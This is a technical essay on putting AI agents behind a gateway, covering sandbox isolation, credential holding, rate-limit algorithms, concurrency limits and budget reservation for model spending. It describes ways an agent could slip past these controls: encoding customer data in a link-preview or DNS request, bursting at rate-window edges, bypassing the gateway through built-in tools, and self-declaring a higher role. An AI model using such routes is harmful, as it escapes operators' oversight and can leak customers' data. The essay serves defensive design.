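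The first step is to deny all network traffic by default. The shop puts the support agent's sandbox on an internal network whose only route out is the gateway. If the agent writes a script that contacts another mail service, the connection fails. Kodathala's version also gives the sandbox no access to the host machine's files, so the runtime's own tools cannot act outside the sandbox except through the gateway. The network rule has to cover every program in the sandbox, because if it restricted only the agent's web tool, the agent could make the same request from the shell.

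The second step is to take the credentials away from the agent. The gateway holds the key for the model provider and the passwords for the database and the mail server. When the agent sends an email, its request contains only a placeholder, such as "mail password". The gateway checks the request against the limits and, if it passes, inserts the real password and forwards it. Akidau and colleagues use the same arrangement for model calls. Each agent proves its identity with its own credential, and the gateway looks up that agent's budget before using the provider's key. A thief who steals an agent's credential can use only what is left of that agent's budget.

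The services should also reject requests from everyone else. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), every interface that can change a company's cloud infrastructure rejects any credential except those of the broker, the component that holds the keys. The shop therefore has to cancel any old keys the agent could still find in its environment or in a forgotten settings file. Pirch and colleagues collected stored credentials from plain OpenClaw, but not from the other three agents.

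Kodathala considers keeping credentials out of the agent's hands a stronger protection than restricting its network access. That is plausible for limiting spending, since a model provider won't serve a caller without a key. It's less convincing for preventing data loss, because an agent can post a customer list on a public website without a password. An operator worried about both spending and data loss should withhold the credentials and restrict the network.

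The third step is to store the limits and the counts outside the sandbox, on a machine the agent has no credentials for. Akidau and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that may make 10 trades an hour. The limit is a counter in the gateway, and the agent can neither read nor change it. If the operator runs several copies of the gateway, the copies have to share one set of counts, as Kodathala warns. Otherwise, five copies that each allow 20 emails an hour would together allow 100.

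The operator should also assign each agent's identity and role. Tran and colleagues insist that a trusted authority should issue permissions, but in their design each agent declares its own role and trust level when it starts, and the control plane derives the agent's permissions from that declaration. An agent could try to get a higher limit by declaring a different role.

The fourth step is to find every other service the sandbox can reach and make sure none gives the agent an unmetered route out of the sandbox.

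### Shared services as a second exit

Even a tightly closed sandbox usually needs a few services on the operator's internal network, such as a package repository or a DNS server. Some of these services make external requests on behalf of any client, so the agent can reach the outside through them without opening an external connection itself.

Suppose the shop's staff chat has a link-preview service that the support agent can reach. The service fetches a web page and returns its title. The agent asks for a preview of a made-up web address that ends with a customer's name and street. The gateway has no record of the request, because the agent sent it straight to the preview service. At the network exit, the operator sees a small request from a service that is allowed to fetch any page. The outside server receives the customer's details, and the request doesn't count against any of the agent's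 limits.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has more authority than its caller, and the caller gets it to use that authority. The server that looks up network addresses can be one too, because it forwards unfamiliar names to outside servers, so the agent can send data out by putting it in a name.

Under Anderson's rule, a service that can reach the outside without passing the check has become part of the security mechanism. It would have to resist tampering and be small enough to verify, and few general-purpose services meet both requirements. The simplest remedy is to cut the sandbox off from the service. If the agent needs the service, the service can send its outgoing requests through the gateway, labelled with the requesting agent, so that they count toward that agent's limits. Counting only the agent's calls to the service is weaker, because one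 call to install a package may set off hundreds of downloads.

Pirch and colleagues make the same point about agents generally. If the operator restricts one channel, an attacker can use any other that is still open. They found that NemoClaw's network filter blocked arbitrary web pages, but the agent could still reach strangers through its ordinary messaging channel. They recommend uniform controls on web browsing, email, messaging, shell commands and add-ons.

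### What the gateway's designer says it cannot cover

The most important limit Kodathala acknowledges in *aiAuthZ* is the bypass described above, in which a runtime that keeps its own overlapping tools can act without going through the gateway. Only the operator can prevent this. Kodathala supplies a program that scans the configuration files of common runtimes and reports an error if such tools are switched on. The operator should run it whenever the configuration changes, since an update that restores one built-in tool is enough to undo the protection.

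The gateway also allows any permitted tool with permitted arguments, so a series of individually acceptable calls can add up to something harmful. It won't stop an owner from doing something destructive that the owner has the right to do. It also won't stop an owner's agent that hostile text has misled, because the gateway checks whose authority the agent is using, and the agent does have the owner's authority. In that case, the only remaining protections are the argument restrictions and rate limits.

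The evidence for those rate limits is thin. Kodathala reconstructed 11 cases from an earlier study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks attacking working agents, and ran each case with six models. Two of the cases involved exhausting resources. One model made the call that would start an endless loop, and the gateway blocked it. No model tried to fill the storage. Kodathala also didn't compare the gateway with a defence that runs inside the agent's process, so the paper doesn't show how much security comes from moving the decision to another machine.

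The design fails if an attacker takes over the gateway's host. Storing the credentials there makes this worse, because the attacker would get every key as well as control of every limit. The shop should therefore give as few people and programs as possible access to that machine.

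## Limiting the rate: windows, buckets and concurrency

Once every request has to pass through the gateway, the gateway needs a rule for which ones to admit. "Ten model calls a minute" is incomplete because it doesn't define when a minute starts or whether all ten calls may come at once. The common algorithms handle these points differently, which matters most when an agent, or an attacker steering it, sends requests at the worst possible moment.

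### Fixed and sliding windows

The simplest algorithm divides time into fixed windows, such as clock minutes, and counts the requests it admits in each. It stores the count and the start of the current window. With a limit of L requests a minute, it handles each request like this:

```
if now >= window_start + 60:
    window_start = now, rounded down to the minute
    count = 0
if count < L:
    count = count + 1
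    admit
else:
    refuse
```

Suppose the shop limits its report writer to 10 model calls a minute. The agent makes 10 calls at 11:59:59 and 10 more at 12:00:00. Neither minute exceeds its limit, but the gateway has admitted 20 calls in about a second. That is the most it can admit in any period of up to a minute, because such a period overlaps at most two windows and the gateway admits at most 10 calls in each. For a limit of L requests per window, the maximum is 2L.

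In *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, Desgats describes the choice of algorithm at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for other companies' websites. He warns that spikes at the boundary between windows can be a problem for services that use a lot of resources. Moving the boundary away from the clock minute doesn't remove the spike. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the documentation for the limits software library, describes a window that starts when the first request arrives. With a limit of ten calls per minute, an agent could start a window with one call, wait 59 seconds, make the other nine, and then make ten more when the window expires.

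A sliding window removes the boundary. The gateway stores the time of every request it has admitted in the last minute:

```
delete all stored times older than now - 60
if number of stored times < L:
    store now
    admit
else:
    refuse
```

This method never admits more than L requests in any minute, though all L can still come at once. It has to store up to L request times for each limit. Desgats rejected it for Cloudflare because it would need too much storage and processing, giving a limit of 5,000 requests an hour as an example. The shop's limit of 20 emails an hour needs only 20 stored times, so the objection hardly applies to it.

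Cloudflare instead chose an approximation that stores two counts, one for the previous minute and one for the current minute. It assumes that the previous minute's requests were evenly spread:

```
at the start of each minute:
    previous = current
    current = 0
for each request:
    f = fraction of the current minute that has passed
    estimate = previous * (1 - f) + current
    if estimate + 1 <= L:
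        current = current + 1
        admit
    else:
        refuse
```

In Desgats's example, the limit is 50 requests a minute. A client made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The estimated count for the last 60 seconds is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, so the next request would exceed the limit.

An agent can exploit the assumption of even spacing by making 50 calls in the last second of one minute and 25 over the first half of the next. At the half-minute mark the estimate is 50 × 0.5 + 25 = 50, so the gateway has admitted 75 calls in about 31 seconds. By the end of the minute the total can approach 100. That is nearly the total a fixed window allows, but the second 50 calls can't arrive in one burst.

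Desgats checked the approximation on 400 million real requests from 270,000 sources and found that the limiter had wrongly admitted or refused 0.003% of them. Three sources exceeded their limit without being stopped, each by less than 15%. Most of the sources presumably had no reason to time their requests to get around the counter, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would limit an agent that did.

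### Token buckets

A token bucket separates the size of a burst from the long-run rate. The bucket holds at most b permits and gains r permits per unit of time. Each request takes one permit, and the gateway refuses a request that finds none. It stores the current level and the time of the last update:

```
level = min(b, level + r * (now - last))
last = now
if level >= 1:
    level = level - 1
    admit
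else:
    refuse
```

The bucket admits at most b + rt requests in any interval of length t, because it holds at most b permits when the interval starts and gains at most rt during it. Each admitted request removes one permit, and the level never goes below zero. *Diffserv Informal Management Model* (Bernet, 2002) uses this inequality to define when network traffic conforms to a token bucket.

With r = 10 a minute and b = 30, an agent can make at most 30 + 10 × 5 = 80 requests in five minutes. It reaches 80 by waiting until the bucket is full, using all 30 permits at once and then using each new one as it arrives. Over a longer period the burst matters less, so the average approaches 10 a minute.

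Model providers use this algorithm too. Anthropic's *Rate limits* documentation says that capacity refills continuously up to the customer's maximum. It warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute might be enforced as one request a second, which would leave the bucket almost no room for bursts.

If permits stand for model tokens, one request can need more permits than the bucket can hold. Bernet describes two ways to handle requests of different sizes. A strict bucket refuses any request that needs more permits than the bucket currently holds, so a bucket of 10,000 permits would never admit a 13,000-token call. A loose bucket admits a request whenever the level is above zero, even if this makes the level negative. It then refuses every request until the refill brings the level back above zero. The loose bucket can therefore admit more than b + rt, by up to the size of one request.

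### The generic cell rate algorithm

The generic cell rate algorithm, or GCRA, enforces the same limit as a token bucket but stores only a single time. It comes from Asynchronous Transfer Mode, an older networking technology that carried data in small packets of equal size called cells. The stored time, `due`, is when the next request would arrive if the agent spaced its requests evenly. T is the even spacing, which is 6 seconds at 10 requests a minute, and `tau` is how far ahead of schedule the agent may run:

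```
if now < due - tau:
    refuse; the agent must wait (due - tau - now)
else:
    due = max(due, now) + T
    admit
```

If `tau` is (b − 1) × T, GCRA admits the same requests as a token bucket of size b, so the bound of b + rt also applies. With b = 30 and T = 6 seconds, `tau` is 174 seconds. When an idle agent sends a burst, each admitted request moves `due` 6 seconds later. After 30 requests, `due` is 180 seconds ahead, which is 6 seconds more than `tau`, so the 31st request has to wait 6 seconds.

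fanf (2024), a blogger, prefers GCRA because it needs half the storage and gives the waiting time almost for free. *Rate Limiting, Cells, and GCRA* recommends it for a different reason, which is that it needs no separate process to keep topping up the buckets. If such a process stopped, every bucket would eventually run dry. The token-bucket code above avoids this too, since it calculates the refill when a request arrives.

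The next table compares the algorithms for a limit of 10 requests a minute, with both the token bucket and GCRA set to b = 10:

| Algorithm | What it stores | Most admitted in one second | Most admitted in one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | A count and a start time | 20 | 20 |
| Sliding window, all times stored | Up to 10 times | 10 | 10 |
| Sliding window, two counts | Two counts and a start time | 10 | 19 |
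| Token bucket | A level and a time | 10 | 20 |
| GCRA | One time | 10 | 20 |

For most of the shop's limits, I/O and storage are negligible, so it can choose a method by how many requests could get through in the worst case. If it has promised its mail service never to send more than 20 emails in any hour, it needs either the full sliding window or a bucket whose capacity b plus an hour's refill is at most 20.

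The gateway has to check and update the stored values in one indivisible step, whichever algorithm it uses. Otherwise two requests that arrive together could both use the last permit. The example code in *Scaling your API with rate limiters* (ptarjan, 2017) runs the token bucket as a script inside Redis, a shared data store, because Redis runs no other operation until the script finishes. Cloudflare's data store made this difficult, which was one of Desgats's reasons for choosing the two counts. The check and update must also be indivisible when several copies of a gateway share a counter.

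### Refusing or delaying

A gateway can refuse a request that exceeds the limit, which network engineers call policing, or hold it until the limit allows it, which they call shaping. *An Architecture for Differentiated Services* (Blake, Black and colleagues, 1998) defines policing as discarding packets according to the state of a meter, and shaping as delaying packets until the traffic fits a set profile. The term "leaky bucket" can be confusing because Bernet uses it for a shaper that releases traffic at a steady rate, while Desgats uses it for a counter that drains over time, which is a token bucket counted in reverse.

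For an agent that waits for each result, short delays usually work better than refusals. Suppose the support agent looks up an order 4 seconds before the next permit is due. The gateway can hold the query until then, and the agent gets its order record and continues. If the gateway refuses instead, the agent's program typically adds the error to the prompt and calls the model again. With a 13,000-token history, that call costs about 4 cents at the shop's prices, and it may lead to a worse action than waiting. The queue of held requests also stays short, because each waiting agent has only one request in it.

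Delaying requests works badly when the wait is long. At 20 emails an hour, an agent that has used up its burst allowance waits 3 minutes for each email. If its program gives up after one minute and tries again, the gateway may send both copies. The gateway should refuse a request when the wait would exceed the program's timeout, and return the waiting time with the refusal.

An agent that doesn't wait for results can also fill the queue. If it sends 20 requests a minute and the gateway releases 10, the queue grows by 10 every minute, so the queue needs its own limit. Anthropic's batch service, which accepts requests for later processing, limits the queue to between 200,000 and 500,000 requests, depending on the customer's tier.

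### Requests in progress

A rate limit controls how often requests start, but not how long they run. By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of requests in progress equals their average arrival rate multiplied by their average duration.

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof. Suppose N requests arrive during a period T, with none in progress at the start or the end, and their durations add up to A. The average number in progress is then A/T, the arrival rate is N/T and the average duration is A/N. Since A/T = (N/T) × (A/N), the law follows. The proof doesn't require requests to arrive steadily or finish in any particular order.

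Suppose the report writer makes streaming model calls, in which the model sends its reply piece by piece over an open connection, and each call takes 100 seconds. If the agent starts calls without waiting for earlier ones to finish, a limit of 10 a minute allows an average of 10 × 100/60, or about 17, in progress at once. With b = 30, up to 46 calls can start within 100 seconds, so the peak can be as high as 46. If the provider slows down and calls take 1,000 seconds, the average can reach about 167 without the agent exceeding its rate limit.

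A concurrency limit closes this gap by counting the requests that have started but not finished:

```
when a request arrives:
    if active < c:
        active = active + 1
        admit
    else:
        refuse, or hold until another request finishes
when a request finishes:
    active = active - 1
```

With c = 5, the gateway never has more than five calls in progress, however slow the provider becomes. For a streaming call, it must reduce the count when the stream ends, not when the first piece arrives.

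If the gateway never registers the end of a request, perhaps because a program crashed, the request's slot would stay occupied forever. Limiters therefore often release slots after a timeout. Sidekiq is a system for running background jobs, and its documentation, *Ent Rate Limiting*, shows a limiter with 50 slots and a lock timeout of 30 seconds. That timeout would be too short for the report writer. If its calls ran for 100 seconds, each slot could have four calls in progress at once.

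Stripe's blog post *Scaling your API with rate limiters* reports that users regularly overloaded its most resource-intensive services by making too many requests at once. Stripe says that a concurrency limit "totally solved this", but gives no measurements. In a talk that ecosyste.ms summarizes, the engineer Jon Moore uses Little's law to argue that rate limiting is the wrong tool altogether. His argument is persuasive for protecting a server's capacity, but much less so for emails and refunds, where the harm depends on how many go out and hardly at all on how long each takes.

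A concurrency limit doesn't bound the rate of short requests either. Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs on demand, allows 1,000 requests in progress by default. If each took 10 milliseconds, Lambda could run 100,000 a second. It therefore also limits requests per second to ten times the concurrency limit, according to AWS's *Understanding Lambda Event Function scaling*.

Stripe applies both limits to payouts, allowing each business at most 15 new payouts a second and 30 requests in progress at once, according to Stripe's *Rate limits*. By Little's law, a business that keeps sending requests faster will reach the rate limit first if they take less than 2 seconds on average, and the concurrency limit first if they take longer.

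### A slow loop over a weekend

An agent can stay within both limits and still run up a large bill. Suppose the report writer gets stuck at 6 p.m. on Friday, repeating the same 18-cent model call, and nobody checks on it until 9 a.m. on Monday. Each call takes 100 seconds, and the agent waits for one to finish before starting the next, so it has only one call in progress at a time and makes 0.6 calls a minute, which is 6% of its rate limit.

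The weekend lasts 63 hours, or 226,800 seconds, so the agent makes 2,268 calls and spends $408.24. If it made calls in parallel and used its full allowance of 10 a minute, with a burst of 30, it could make 30 + 10 × 3,780 = 37,830 calls and spend $6,809.40. Both figures assume the prompt stays the same size, and a growing history would raise them.

The provider's rate limits allow far more. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, a customer may use 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the shop's prices, that is $12 a minute, or $45,360 over the weekend. A separate monthly spending cap of $500 would stop an agent spending at that rate after about 42 minutes, but it would also stop the shop's other agents on the same account until the next month. Anthropic also has a ramp limit, which restricts how far usage can rise above its recent peak, but a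 slow loop never speeds up enough to reach it.

Lowering the rate limit isn't practical. To keep the weekend's cost under $50, the shop would have to limit the report writer to about 4 calls an hour, but it may need 100 in a busy hour on Monday. A $50 budget would stop the loop after 277 calls, at about 1:40 a.m. on Saturday, without lowering the hourly limit.

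## Limiting the total when a call's cost is known only afterwards

The provider reports a call's cost only after the call finishes, so the gateway has to admit or refuse each call before its cost is available. A $50 budget would stop the weekend loop after 277 calls only if every call cost exactly 18 cents and the gateway had that figure in advance.

### Why the price is unknown in advance

The main unknown is the length of the reply. The report writer's 50,000-token prompt costs 15 cents at the shop's prices, and a typical reply of 2,000 tokens adds 3 cents. If the shop allows replies of up to 16,000 tokens, the reply alone could cost 24 cents.

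Many models also reason at length before they answer, and providers bill for this reasoning even if they don't show it to the customer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, this reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. In its example, 1,024 of the model's 1,186 output tokens were hidden reasoning.

Caching can make a call much cheaper than expected. If a prompt begins with text that Anthropic has recently processed, that part costs a tenth of the usual price, according to *Token Budgets*. The report writer's prompt would then cost as little as 1.5 cents. But the gateway has no guarantee that the text is still in the provider's cache. A call with the same prompt might cost 2 cents if the prompt is fully cached and the reply is short, or 39 cents if nothing is cached and the reply is as long as allowed.

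Retries also complicate this, because client libraries often resend failed requests automatically. If the library makes three attempts and the agent's own program also tries three times, one step can produce nine requests. OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises developers to turn off the library's retries or count them toward one overall limit. The gateway can treat each attempt as a separate call, but an attempt that returned nothing useful may still have cost money.

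### How far spending can exceed a budget

The simplest gateway adds a call's cost to a running total when the call finishes, and admits new calls as long as the total is below the budget. Jausovec's *Agentgateway rate limiting for agents* shows this with an open-source gateway, a budget of 150 tokens a minute, and calls that each used about 40 tokens. The total reached 155 before the gateway refused a call, because it had admitted the last call while the total was still below 150. If an agent makes one call at a time, the total can exceed the budget by at most the cost of one call.

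Parallel calls make it much larger. Let B be the budget, k the most calls that can be in progress at once and c the most that any call can cost. Consider the last call the gateway admits. At that moment, the recorded total is less than B. The only costs missing from it are those of calls in progress, and there are at most k of these, including the new one. Together they can add at most kc, so:

total spending < B + kc

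Spending can come as close to this bound as the prices allow. Suppose B is $100, k is 50 and c is $2. The recorded total is $99.99, no calls are in progress, and 50 calls arrive together. The gateway admits them all. If each costs $2, the agent's total spending reaches $199.99, almost twice its budget.

Without a concurrency limit, the maximum overspend depends on how many calls can overlap. The report writer's rate limit of 10 calls a minute with a burst of 30 allows up to 46 calls in progress if each takes at most 100 seconds. At 39 cents each, those calls could exceed the budget by up to $17.94. If calls can run indefinitely, the overspend has no limit.

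Khan reproduced this fault with three agents sharing a budget of $0.0006. Each agent made one call costing $0.00023, so the budget covered two calls but not three. All three agents checked the budget before any call had finished, and together they spent $0.00069. This happened in all 30 trials. Khan wrote the program to have this fault and set the model's randomness to zero, so the trials were nearly identical. They show how the overspending happens, but not how often it would happen in practice.

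### Setting money aside before the call

The gateway can prevent the overshoot by reserving the largest possible cost of each call before admitting it. When the call finishes, the gateway settles the reservation by replacing it with the actual cost:

```
before a call:
    c = largest possible cost of this call
    if spent + reserved + c <= B:
        reserved = reserved + c
        admit
    else:
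        refuse
after the call:
    reserved = reserved - c
    spent = spent + actual cost
```

This rule keeps `spent + reserved` at or below B. The sum starts at zero. Admitting a call raises it by c, but only when the result is at most B. Settling a call replaces c with the actual cost, which is no larger, so the sum can't rise. Calls in progress have used at most the amount reserved for them, so actual spending can't exceed B either.

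The proof requires c to be a true maximum. As with a rate limit, the gateway also has to check and update the sum in one indivisible step. When Khan added a lock and a reservation to the three-agent program, none of the 30 trials overspent. In a less artificial test, 160 runs with two models and varying randomness also stayed within budget.

The gateway calculates c by adding the most the prompt could cost to the price of the longest reply allowed. For the report writer, that is 15 cents plus 24 cents, or 39 cents. The gateway has to either set the limit on reply length itself or refuse calls that lack one. Otherwise the agent could leave the limit out, and c would have to cover the longest reply the model can produce.

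This guarantee leaves some of the budget unused. In the $100 example, 50 calls in progress reserve the whole budget, so the gateway refuses other calls. If the 50 calls cost 40 cents each, $80 of that reservation was unnecessary. The $80 becomes available again when the calls finish. But once less than $2 of the budget remains, the gateway refuses every call that could cost $2, even though a typical one would cost 40 cents.

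Leaving $2 of a $100 budget unused hardly matters, but the unused share can be larger in a small budget. Suppose the shop allows the report writer 50 cents per report. After one 18-cent call, reserving another 39 cents would bring the total to 57 cents, so the gateway refuses the second call and 32 cents go unused. If the shop lowers the reply cap to 4,000 tokens, the reservation falls to 21 cents and a second call fits. Alternatively, the gateway could lower the cap only when money runs short. Here, the remaining 32 cents would pay for the prompt and about 11,300 tokens of reply. Either way, the agent may get a reply that is cut off.

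Khan saw the same effect when adding reservations to Rig, a framework for building agents. With a budget of 5 cents for 40 small tasks, the software admitted 22 and refused 18. It spent 4.04 cents, compared with a projected 7.3 cents without a limit. The average call cost less than 0.2 cents but reserved more than five times that, so the remaining 0.96 cents was too little to admit another call.

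### How much to set aside

The amount of idle money depends on how closely the gateway can estimate the cost. Khan compared three estimators:

| Estimator | Amount reserved, as a multiple of the actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Static: request size in bytes, with a safety margin | 6.20 on average, 2.51 at the median | Negligible |
| Adaptive version of the static estimator | 2.11 at the median | Negligible |
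| Exact token counting | About 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

Khan sums up the static estimator as reserving four to six times the actual cost. The median is much lower than the average, so a minority of calls with very large reservations must account for much of the excess. At six times the actual cost, an operator running 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would reserve $3,000 a day to spend $500. An operator with a prepaid account may therefore need to keep more money on deposit, but if the provider bills afterwards, the gateway only records the reservation and no money is set aside.

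The safety margin can't be cut much. In Khan's tests with Anthropic models, the estimate without a margin was too low by a factor of up to 1.88, in requests with nested tool descriptions. The static estimator doubles that estimate, which is only slightly more than enough to cover the largest error. An attacker might craft text that produces more tokens per byte than any text the operator tested. When Khan simulated the same reservation rule with a cruder estimator, spending exceeded the limit with models from Anthropic and from Groq, another provider.

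Exact counting looks best in the table, but its delay of over a second is a lot for an agent that makes many short calls. It also can't predict the length of the reply, so a ratio close to 1 is plausible only if replies come close to their cap or make up little of the cost. All of Khan's test workloads were retry loops, and the ratio would probably be worse for an agent whose replies vary more in length. The static estimator also suits a payload-blind gateway better, because it needs only the size of the request, the model's name and the cap on the reply, while exact counting needs the text.

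### Hidden reasoning

If a provider's cap on the reply covers only the visible text, hidden reasoning can push the actual cost above c, and the proof fails. Khan therefore excludes reasoning models from the guarantee, naming OpenAI's o-series, Anthropic's extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1. Hidden reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible reply, so an ordinary safety margin won't cover it.

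For OpenAI's models, this exclusion seems too broad. OpenAI documents that `max_output_tokens` caps reasoning and visible text together. If the gateway sets it on every call, c is a true maximum again. An operator should check for each model whether the output cap covers reasoning. If it doesn't, the operator needs to set a separate limit on reasoning, where the provider offers one, and include it in the reservation.

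Even with a cap that works, reasoning makes reservations much larger. OpenAI recommends that developers starting out with its reasoning models allow at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. At the shop's price of $15 per million tokens, that means reserving 37.5 cents for the output alone, even if the model uses only a few hundred tokens. With a lower cap, the model may reach the limit while still reasoning, and the customer then pays for the prompt and the reasoning but gets no visible answer.

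### When the reported cost is wrong or missing

The gateway settles each call using the usage figures the provider returns. If those figures are too low, the gateway releases too much of the reservation and admits calls the budget can't cover. Khan simulated this with costs recorded from real calls and 1,000 sessions for each condition. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 sessions exceeded their budgets. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 exceeded them, by 138% on average.

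In a similar simulation with a provider that reported a fifth of the true usage, checking the total against the provider's bill after every three calls cut the average overshoot to 23%. That assumes an up-to-date bill, which providers may not offer. Under-reporting by a factor of five is also extreme, but Khan cites four bug reports from one agent framework, Pydantic AI, about missing or incorrect usage figures.

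If the provider doesn't report a call's cost, the safe response is to count the whole reservation as spent. An operator who doesn't trust the provider's figures can do this for every call. The budget then runs out sooner, but the limit no longer depends on those figures.

A crash creates a similar problem. Suppose the gateway sends a $2 call and loses power before the reply arrives. If it kept its reservations only in memory, it would restart with no record of the call. If it sent the call again, the shop might pay twice, and if the call sends an email, the customer might get two copies.

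*Agent libOS*, Zhang's design for the software layer beneath agents, handles a call whose cost isn't known in advance in three steps: prepare, dispatch and settle. The software first writes a durable record of what it intends to do and reserves whatever limited resources the action needs. It sends the request only after that. When the result arrives, it records the outcome and the resources used.

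If the software restarts and finds a request it sent but has no confirmed result for, it marks the outcome as unknown. It doesn't assume the request failed, and it doesn't resend it. If the provider offers a receipt, the software can look it up. Otherwise it can flag the task for attention.

A spending gateway can apply the same rule to money by keeping each call's reservation until someone finds the call on the bill. The spending limit then holds through a crash, but unresolved calls reduce the amount available for new ones. Ten unresolved calls with $2 reservations would make $20 of a $100 budget unavailable until someone resolved them.

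### Several copies of the gateway

Operators often run several copies of a gateway so that one can fail without stopping every agent. If the copies keep separate counts, n copies with a limit of L can admit nL, as with the limit on emails. In Jausovec's demonstration with the 150-token budget, an agent that had used up its budget at one copy got another 150 tokens at a second. An operator who adds copies to handle more traffic therefore raises every limit without changing any setting.

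Jausovec fixed this by moving the count into a shared store. Once the agent had used up its budget at one copy, the other refused its next request immediately. But every copy now has to contact the store, which adds a short delay and makes all of them depend on it. If the store fails, Jausovec's gateway refuses requests by default.

A shared counter doesn't remove the overshoot from parallel calls. If each of five copies allows k calls in progress and records their costs only afterwards, spending can approach B + 5kc, where B is the budget and c is the maximum cost of a call. To prevent this, the reservations have to be in the shared store too.

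Dividing the budget evenly avoids the shared store but leaves money unspent when traffic is uneven. If five copies split $100, each gets $20, and an agent whose calls all went to one copy would have to stop after spending $20.

As a compromise, each copy can draw a block of, say, $10 from the shared budget and apply the reservation rule to that block. The copies together never draw more than $100, and each contacts the store only when it needs more money. But when one of five copies runs out, the other four could still hold up to $40 unused. Khan sketches such a scheme but leaves its full implementation and evaluation to future work.

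### How existing systems keep the account

Cloudflare's gateway for AI traffic checks recorded spending before each request and adds the request's cost after the reply. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* calls this "eventually consistent" and warns that a burst of simultaneous requests can exceed the limit. This overshoot matches the B + kc formula, so an operator using this feature should also limit how many calls can be in progress at once. The limits cover only models whose prices Cloudflare knows, and the costs are estimates. When a limit is reached, the gateway refuses requests or, if configured to, sends them to a cheaper model.

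According to AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, Amazon's gateway deducts only an estimate of the input tokens before it sends a request. When the reply arrives, it corrects the count to the actual input and output. The limit applies to tokens per minute, so it doesn't cap the total cost of a task.

Deducting the input cost in advance protects the budget more when input makes up a larger share of the call's cost. In a typical report-writer call, input makes up 96% of the tokens and 83% of the cost, so the deduction covers most of the cost. An agent that sends short prompts and gets long replies would have almost nothing deducted in advance, and many of its calls could start before the first correction.

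The gateway also lets requests through when the limiting service is unavailable. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* advises operators not to rely on these limits alone for security.

| System | Before the call | After the call | What can still exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Compares recorded spending with the limit | Adds the estimated cost | The full cost of calls in progress |
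| AWS | Deducts the estimated input tokens | Corrects to the actual input and output | The output of calls in progress, and errors in the input estimate |
| Zhang's *Agent libOS* | Stores the intended action and the reservation | Records the outcome, or marks it as unknown | Any cost above the reservation |

Khan's experiments suggest that the difference matters in practice. Under a 2-cent budget, a retry loop overspent in all 30 runs with LiteLLM, another gateway that recorded costs only after each call, but in none of the runs with reservations. These runs were also nearly identical, so they provide little more evidence than a single comparison.

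### Quotas and spending caps at the model provider

Model providers also have to decide how to count a reply they haven't produced yet. OpenAI counts each request toward the customer's tokens-per-minute limit as the larger of the maximum reply length and an estimate based on the size of the request. A short prompt with a maximum reply length of 16,000 tokens therefore uses 16,000 tokens of the limit, even if the reply is one word. An agent limited to 150,000 tokens a minute could make only nine such calls a minute. OpenAI advises developers to set the maximum close to the reply length they expect.

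Anthropic counts output tokens toward its rate limits as the model produces them, regardless of the maximum reply length. It therefore notes that these limits give customers no reason to set a low maximum. But a customer that reserves money for each call at its own gateway still has a reason to keep the maximum low, because a higher one makes each reservation larger.

Providers' monthly spending controls differ in whether they stop use or only report it. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which send a notification while traffic continues, from hard limits, which block further requests. A customer can set a hard limit for the whole organization or one project, but has to switch enforcement on. Once usage reaches the customer's spend limit, Anthropic refuses requests until the date given in the error message or until the customer raises or removes the limit.

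Google's spending caps stop use of its Gemini models after a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime, according to the company's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a similar cap that blocks the service until the next budget period, typically the start of the next month. OpenAI also warns that its hard limits aren't instantaneous and that spending can slightly exceed them.

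Because of such delays, Google Cloud suggests setting the cap slightly below the real limit. The shop can estimate the gap from its own rate limits. During a ten-minute delay, the report writer can start at most 30 + 10 × 10 = 130 calls, which would cost $23.40 at 18 cents each or $50.70 at the maximum of 39 cents. Calls already in progress when the delay begins could add up to $17.94. If the report writer were the shop's only agent and the shop could afford $500 a month, a cap of about $430 would leave enough to cover all these calls.

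## Dividing limits among sub-agents and accounts

A provider's monthly cap covers a whole account, but most of the shop's own limits apply to one agent or one task. Those limits control total spending only if the number of agents is fixed, but many agents can start sub-agents to do parts of a task. If every agent may spend $10 and the report writer starts three sub-agents, the four can spend $40. Similarly, a customer who opens 50 accounts gets 50 times the limit meant for one customer.

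In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) retell how two agents in a four-agent research system with no budget kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, running up a $47,000 bill. They propose giving each agent a contract that states what it may use, with each sub-agent's allowance taken out of its parent's.

### The conservation rule

A contract in this framework specifies the agent's input, its expected output, the tools it may use, its budgets, a time limit, the criteria for success and the events that end the contract. It can set budgets for several resources at once, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5. Using up any one of these budgets ends the contract.

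Let B be the budget for one meter and cⱼ the amount that agent j has used. Ye and Tan's conservation rule is that the agents' total use may not exceed the budget:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

The rule has to hold separately for every meter. To enforce it when an agent delegates, they require the sub-agents' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's. That leaves out the parent's own calls. A parent that gives away its whole budget and then makes one more call has broken the rule, so the gateway should check a slightly stricter condition. If u is what the parent uses itself and b₁ to bₖ are the budgets it gives to its k sub-agents, then:

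u + b₁ + … + bₖ ≤ B

This condition is enough to limit a whole tree of agents. An agent with no sub-agents can use at most its own budget. A parent uses u and its sub-agents use at most b₁ to bₖ respectively, so that branch uses at most B. The same argument applies at each level up to the top.

Suppose the shop gives a coordinator agent $10 to review a month of damaged parcels. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs, so the coordinator keeps $1. It divides the other $9 among three sub-agents in the ratio 3:2:1, according to how hard it expects their work to be. Two of them start sub-agents of their own:

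| Agent | Budget | Keeps | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | $10.00 | $1.00 | $9.00 to three sub-agents |
| Claims investigator | $4.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 to each of four sub-agents |
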